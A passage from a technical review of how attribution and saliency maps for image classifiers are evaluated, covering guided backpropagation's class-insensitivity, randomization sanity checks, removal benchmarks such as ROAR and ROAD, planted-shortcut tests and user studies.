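Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, but its backward rule produces something close to the image anyway. Suppose an image patch (1, 1) activates four filters, two with weights (1, 0) and two with weights (0, 1). Two classes combine the filters with opposite weights:

| | Weights on the four filters | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
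|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 2, −1, 1, −2 | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Class 2 | −2, 1, −1, 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) |

The plain gradients are exact opposites, but without the negative weights both guided results point roughly in the direction of the patch. The remaining differences average out as the number of filters grows. Nie and colleagues estimate that a random network needs at most on the order of 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours to return the image with a small error.

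Small filters make the image easier to recover, since each filter covers only a few of its values. In the experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered the image less well than a convolutional one with 64 filters. The deconvolutional network method relies on recorded max-pooling positions. On random networks, it recovered the image when the network had max-pooling and gave only noise when it didn't.

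Training changes which parts of the image guided backpropagation recovers. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so guided backpropagation drops the patches without them, and higher layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 only up to a late convolutional layer and left the rest random. The map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's, so the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a class, contributed almost nothing to the map. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

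### Backward rules that lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in many more methods. One widely used version of layer-wise relevance propagation keeps only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Products of such matrices tend to send every starting point in the same direction. Suppose each layer has two neurons and passes 70% of a neuron's relevance to the one directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the "cat" neuron for one map and on the "dog" neuron for the other, the shares are:

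| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers the starting class has almost no effect. Negative entries in a layer's matrix can prevent this. For example, a layer that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1) keeps the two vectors at right angles however many times it is applied.

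The researchers checked this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point the same way. The similarity was at least 0.99 for almost all the modified backward rules, including PatternAttribution, which had withstood both the constant shift and the distractors. The basic relevance rule, which equals gradient times input, and DeepLIFT did not have this problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass down, and it failed like the others when the researchers removed that mixing.

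Their other test, which needs no random weights, compared a trained network's maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. The methods that had lost class information gave nearly identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Maps without class information may still be useful where small local details are enough to recognise a condition. Sixt and colleagues give the example of signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

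Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) combine the two explanations in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Guided backpropagation and the positive relevance rule both discard negative terms during the backward pass, and each time this makes the signal more like the layer's own activations. They prove that any rule of this kind approximately returns the image in a random network with one hidden layer, provided the weights are equally likely to point in every direction. They interpret the maps as showing which information from the input the network uses, rather than as scores for pixels. This interpretation fits the trained convolutional layers that Nie and colleagues studied, but it does not explain why the network chose one class over another. In their 2026 checklist, Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules as a choice that papers should state,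 because these rules usually lead to failure on these tests.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar maps from the two networks therefore do not necessarily mean that the method is flawed.

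They therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, a network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some of the digits had a shape beside them, and one network learned to name the shape while a second learned to name the digit. In a third, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from one group of classes counted as the answer. On all of these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation differed clearly between trained and random networks, and in the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the correct one.

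This evidence consists of example maps and does not contradict the earlier findings. The baboon is never the answer in the espresso task, so the convolutional layers can learn to ignore it, and guided backpropagation reflects those layers. The examples do not show that guided backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one network, which Nie, Sixt and their colleagues found it fails to do.

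*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did badly under randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that covers an image's top-ranked patches and measures how far the prediction falls.

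One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

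The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around each block unchanged, so randomizing one late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful map should then barely change.

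Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their objections do not account for the class problem, because comparing two classes in a trained network involves no randomized layers.

### Repairs since 2023

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, modified the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Their version, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. With less noise in their maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked less sensitive to the weights than in the original test, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about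 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for a small part of that gap.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two pictures. It measures how complex a map is by the entropy $\xi$ of its values, which is low when most pixels have similar attributions and high when the values are spread out. The score is the relative rise after the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

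If a map's complexity rises from 2 to 3 when the network is randomized, the score is 0.5. None of the ten methods tested scored best on all four combinations of network and dataset. The score assumes that a random network should produce a more complicated map than a trained one, and it does not check whether the trained network's map is correct.

Researchers still use the original procedure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object-detection networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes a vision transformer from the top, finds little correlation between the new maps and the originals, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of pure noise would also have little correlation with each other.

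A method can also be designed to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that a digit 3 no longer appears in the attribution map when the network was trained on randomized data. This removes a misleading outline but does not show that the remaining pixels are the ones the trained network used. Grad-CAM passed both tests but still highlighted animals in a part of the image that the modified VGG-16 could not use.

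## Removal tests, known answers and human users

A map can pass the randomization tests and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check whether the highlighted pixels matter, researchers remove them and measure how the prediction changes, or build a task in which they already know which pixels matter. They also test whether the maps help people do their work.

### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

The deletion test blanks out the pixels or patches that an attribution map ranks highest, a few at a time, and runs the network after each step. If the map is faithful, the class score should drop early. Suppose the class probability starts at 0.9 and each step removes a quarter of the image. The probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when one map sets the order, and to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 when another does. The areas under the two curves are 0.25 and 0.50, so the first map scores better. The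 insertion test instead starts with a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Both tests are still routine. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them to compare maps, including Grad-CAM's, for a model that answers questions about images.

Their flaw is the one that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warned of in 2016. The network has seen no images like these in training, so its score may fall whichever pixels are missing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three overwrote the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth hid it from the attention step, so that the transformer computed its answer without it. These are the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better):

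| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest brightness | White | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

"Black" here was a value far darker than anything in the test scans, and it ruined the prediction so quickly that a random removal order did about as well as the best map. Hiding patches from attention separated the methods clearly. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers with gradients, were the top two methods each time, but which came first depended on the type of removal. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for a more accurate classifier.

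Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from its use of class information. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, the area under its attention-masking curve worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random baseline of 0.512.

### Remove and retrain

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to identify most objects.

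Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds this retraining into the test. For each attribution method they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the result. A good method should remove what the new network needs, so lower accuracy is better. They tested 18 methods on ImageNet, on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (bird species), with five training runs for each combination. Random rankings and an edge detector served as controls. With 90% of the pixels gone, the accuracies were:

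| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 69.77% | 82.90% | 64.54% |
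| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41% | 27.81% | 14.93% |
| Integrated gradients, VarGrad | 25.25% | 25.15% | 16.43% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking here, although guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single integrated gradients map, despite taking 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods.

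A small part of this gain comes from how the benchmark handles signs. It ranks signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative attribution counts as the least important and stays in the picture. Squaring a single map moves such pixels to the top, and that alone made the three basic methods slightly better than a random ranking. The rest of the gain came from averaging squared noisy maps, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this works. They noticed that the two successful variants removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

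They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but set it aside because it separated the methods poorly. Its results deserve more attention because they nearly reverse the ranking from the removal test. When the new network saw only 10% of the pixels in the Birdsnap photographs, its accuracy was 37.24% with randomly chosen pixels, 55.89% with SmoothGrad-Squared on integrated gradients, 62.64% with integrated gradients alone and 65.36% with plain SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, which had done worst in the removal test.

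### Reading the class from the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced the contradiction to the shape of the removed region. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a grey patch. The retrained network uses the patch's position to answer correctly, so the good map gets a bad score.

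They tested how well a network could classify CIFAR-10 images from real masks alone. Trained on the masks from SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, with no pixel values, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

The correction, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels so that a network can hardly detect where they were. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. If the adjacent pixels are 0.8 and the diagonal ones 0.2, the filled value is 0.6 before the noise. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

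The researchers ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the removed pixels with a fixed grey and 0.61 with the new filling. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94, depending on the order of removal), so the researchers dropped retraining, which cut the running time to about 1% of ROAR's. When they removed the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients was the worst of its family with grey filling and the best with the new filling.

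Researchers now often use ROAD alongside the deletion test. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that their spectral version of integrated gradients had the best combined ROAD score on all three ImageNet classifiers they tested.

Filling in the erased pixels does not remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), a revision of a 2023 critique, compared two rankings that did not depend on any network. One erased random single pixels from photographs of birds, and the other erased a random rectangle of the same total area. With 90% of the area erased, retrained accuracy was 61.95% for the scattered pixels and 5.33% for the rectangle. Erasing a solid block removes information that neighbouring pixels would preserve if the erased pixels were scattered, so methods with compact maps have an advantage.

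They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods before testing them. Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that enlarges bright spots by giving each pixel the highest value nearby improved the scores in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively. Grad-CAM's scores showed no clear change because its maps are already coarse. Across methods, the smoothness of the unprocessed masks accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

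This is a serious problem for anyone who uses either benchmark to choose the best method. It does not prove that blurred maps are worse, because neighbouring pixels often matter together, and blurring a noisy map may produce a better ranking even though it adds no information. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness next to its score.

### Which network the test examines

ROAR has another weakness that no choice of replacement pixels can fix, because the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a hospital stamps the same label in the left and right corners of its X-rays, and a classifier uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left label. When that label is removed, the retrained network learns to use the right label, accuracy stays the same, and the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network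 and the problem with redundant inputs, and they test several levels of removal so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal redundancy.

The ROAR paper includes an artificial example with 16 features, of which four carried the answer, and a strong shared disturbance added to all 16. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, and the researchers took this as a failure of the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone. But a least-squares model needs the 12 features to cancel the shared disturbance, so removing them does harm it. The deletion test correctly measured the original model's reliance on those features, while ROAR measured where the information lies in the data.

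*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network once on images with random parts missing, so that it is trained to handle holes, and uses that one network to evaluate every method. The test never removes more of an image than the fine-tuning did. For example, if the fine-tuning removed up to 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels and the map marks 4,000 as important, the test removes a random 1,000 of those 4,000. Because the random masks do not depend on any map, the network cannot learn from them to infer the class from the holes.

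They checked the test by taking a good attribution method and corrupting its maps by increasing amounts, so the correct ranking of the maps was known. Their test recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series, while the ordinary removal test sometimes scored random maps above maps that matched the known answer. Their test still evaluates a fine-tuned network instead of the original, but that network is closer to the original than one trained from scratch.

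If developers prepare a model in advance, they can test the same model that people use instead of a substitute. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes how the language model RoBERTa can learn to handle hidden words during its normal fine-tuning, without losing performance on any of 16 datasets.

### Planted shortcuts and expert outlines

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on them, and a faithful attribution map should highlight the background.

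They compared the maps with two target maps, using a similarity score whose maximum is 1. The first target gave all the importance to the background. The gradient scored 0.62 on it and integrated gradients 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. The second target weighted the background by what each method highlighted when the animal was absent. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this target, and VarGrad was best at 0.98. VarGrad probably scored so differently on the two targets because it concentrates on a few spots, which cannot match a fully shaded background. The second target partly comes from the method under test, so a high score on it is weaker evidence.

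Other faults were harder to see in the maps. When the researchers gave a training image the wrong label, the maps looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99.

The background test is also easier than real auditing, because the researchers knew what to look for. In a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo, Muelly and two colleagues studied users who did not know which shortcut a network had learned. The maps were ineffective for these users, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. They also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use.

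FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds made of separate parts, gives a known answer without planting a fault. Researchers can remove a beak or a tail, measure how the prediction changes, and compare that change with the importance the attribution map gives the part. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds alongside deletion and insertion because removing a whole part disturbs the picture less than blanking out areas of it.

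In medicine, attribution maps are usually compared with an expert's outline of the disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods this way on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located the disease better than the other six, but all seven were clearly worse than radiologists, and Grad-CAM's gap with radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. As in other overlap tests, a mismatch can come from the network as well as from the map, and a match does not prove that the map is faithful. Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant breast scan in which every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores over the whole test set differed widely.

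### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Guided backpropagation does badly in most of these tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reports that it failed both the randomization test and ROAR. It did beat the gradient and integrated gradients in Binder and colleagues' patch-covering test, which involves no retraining and favours maps that follow whole objects.

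Grad-CAM usually does well. It passed the randomization tests under most measures, did best or nearly best on the breast scans, and did best in the chest X-ray comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) also found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that Grad-CAM's maps marked features that mattered to the network, while integrated gradients and DeepSHAP scored relatively low in removal tests despite their axioms. Some of Grad-CAM's success may come from its coarse, compact maps, which have an advantage in removal tests. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on the breast scans, but the proof of HiResCAM's faithfulness does not cover the transformer used there.

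Results conflict most sharply on averaging over noise. SmoothGrad-Squared beat plain SmoothGrad by a wide margin in ROAR, but plain SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients beat the squared version in ROAD. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often near the bottom on another. They advise using several measures and reporting the disagreements.

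### What maps do for people

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), the largest survey of user studies, covers 68 studies of maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people who saw maps with people who did not. Maps improved performance in at least one condition in 55.3% of the 47, made no difference in at least one condition in 70.2%, and made performance worse in 29.8%. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes.

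How much the maps helped people depended most on the task. They were most consistently useful for discovering that a classifier relied on something it should ignore. They also helped people learn how a classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but not why it confused two similar species of fox. A map shows which parts of an image the network used, and the maps for right and wrong fox predictions were nearly the same.

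People who had to classify the images themselves rarely benefited from attribution maps, whether they were looking at ordinary photographs or difficult bird species. The same was usually true of specialists reading medical or sonar images. In one study, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Several studies found that maps made people more willing to accept a prediction, including a wrong one. One clear exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to recognise similar categories did better afterwards without them.

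The planted-shortcut experiment of Adebayo and colleagues shows why even shortcut detection is not secure. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers and to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each one. The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
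| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median tester gave the normal classifier and the one with the shortcut the same rating. Testers most firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. Müller reports a similar difference from another group's study, in which Grad-CAM helped people notice that a network relied on an artefact, while those using integrated gradients did no better than chance.

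A bad map can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw a map that marked eye-catching parts of the image but had no connection with the classifier predicted less accurately than those who saw no map. Müller found that scores from automatic tests typically diverge from results with people, which is a reason to distrust those scores as a guide to usefulness.

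Most of this evidence comes from lay people, who took part in at least 61.8% of the studies, while specialists in the subject of the images took part in 8.8%. Recent studies have not filled this gap. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, but people can trust a classifier more without using it any better. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) measured the accuracy of experts, all of whom saw explanations based on named concepts and could correct the model. Those who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75% for the others, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09).
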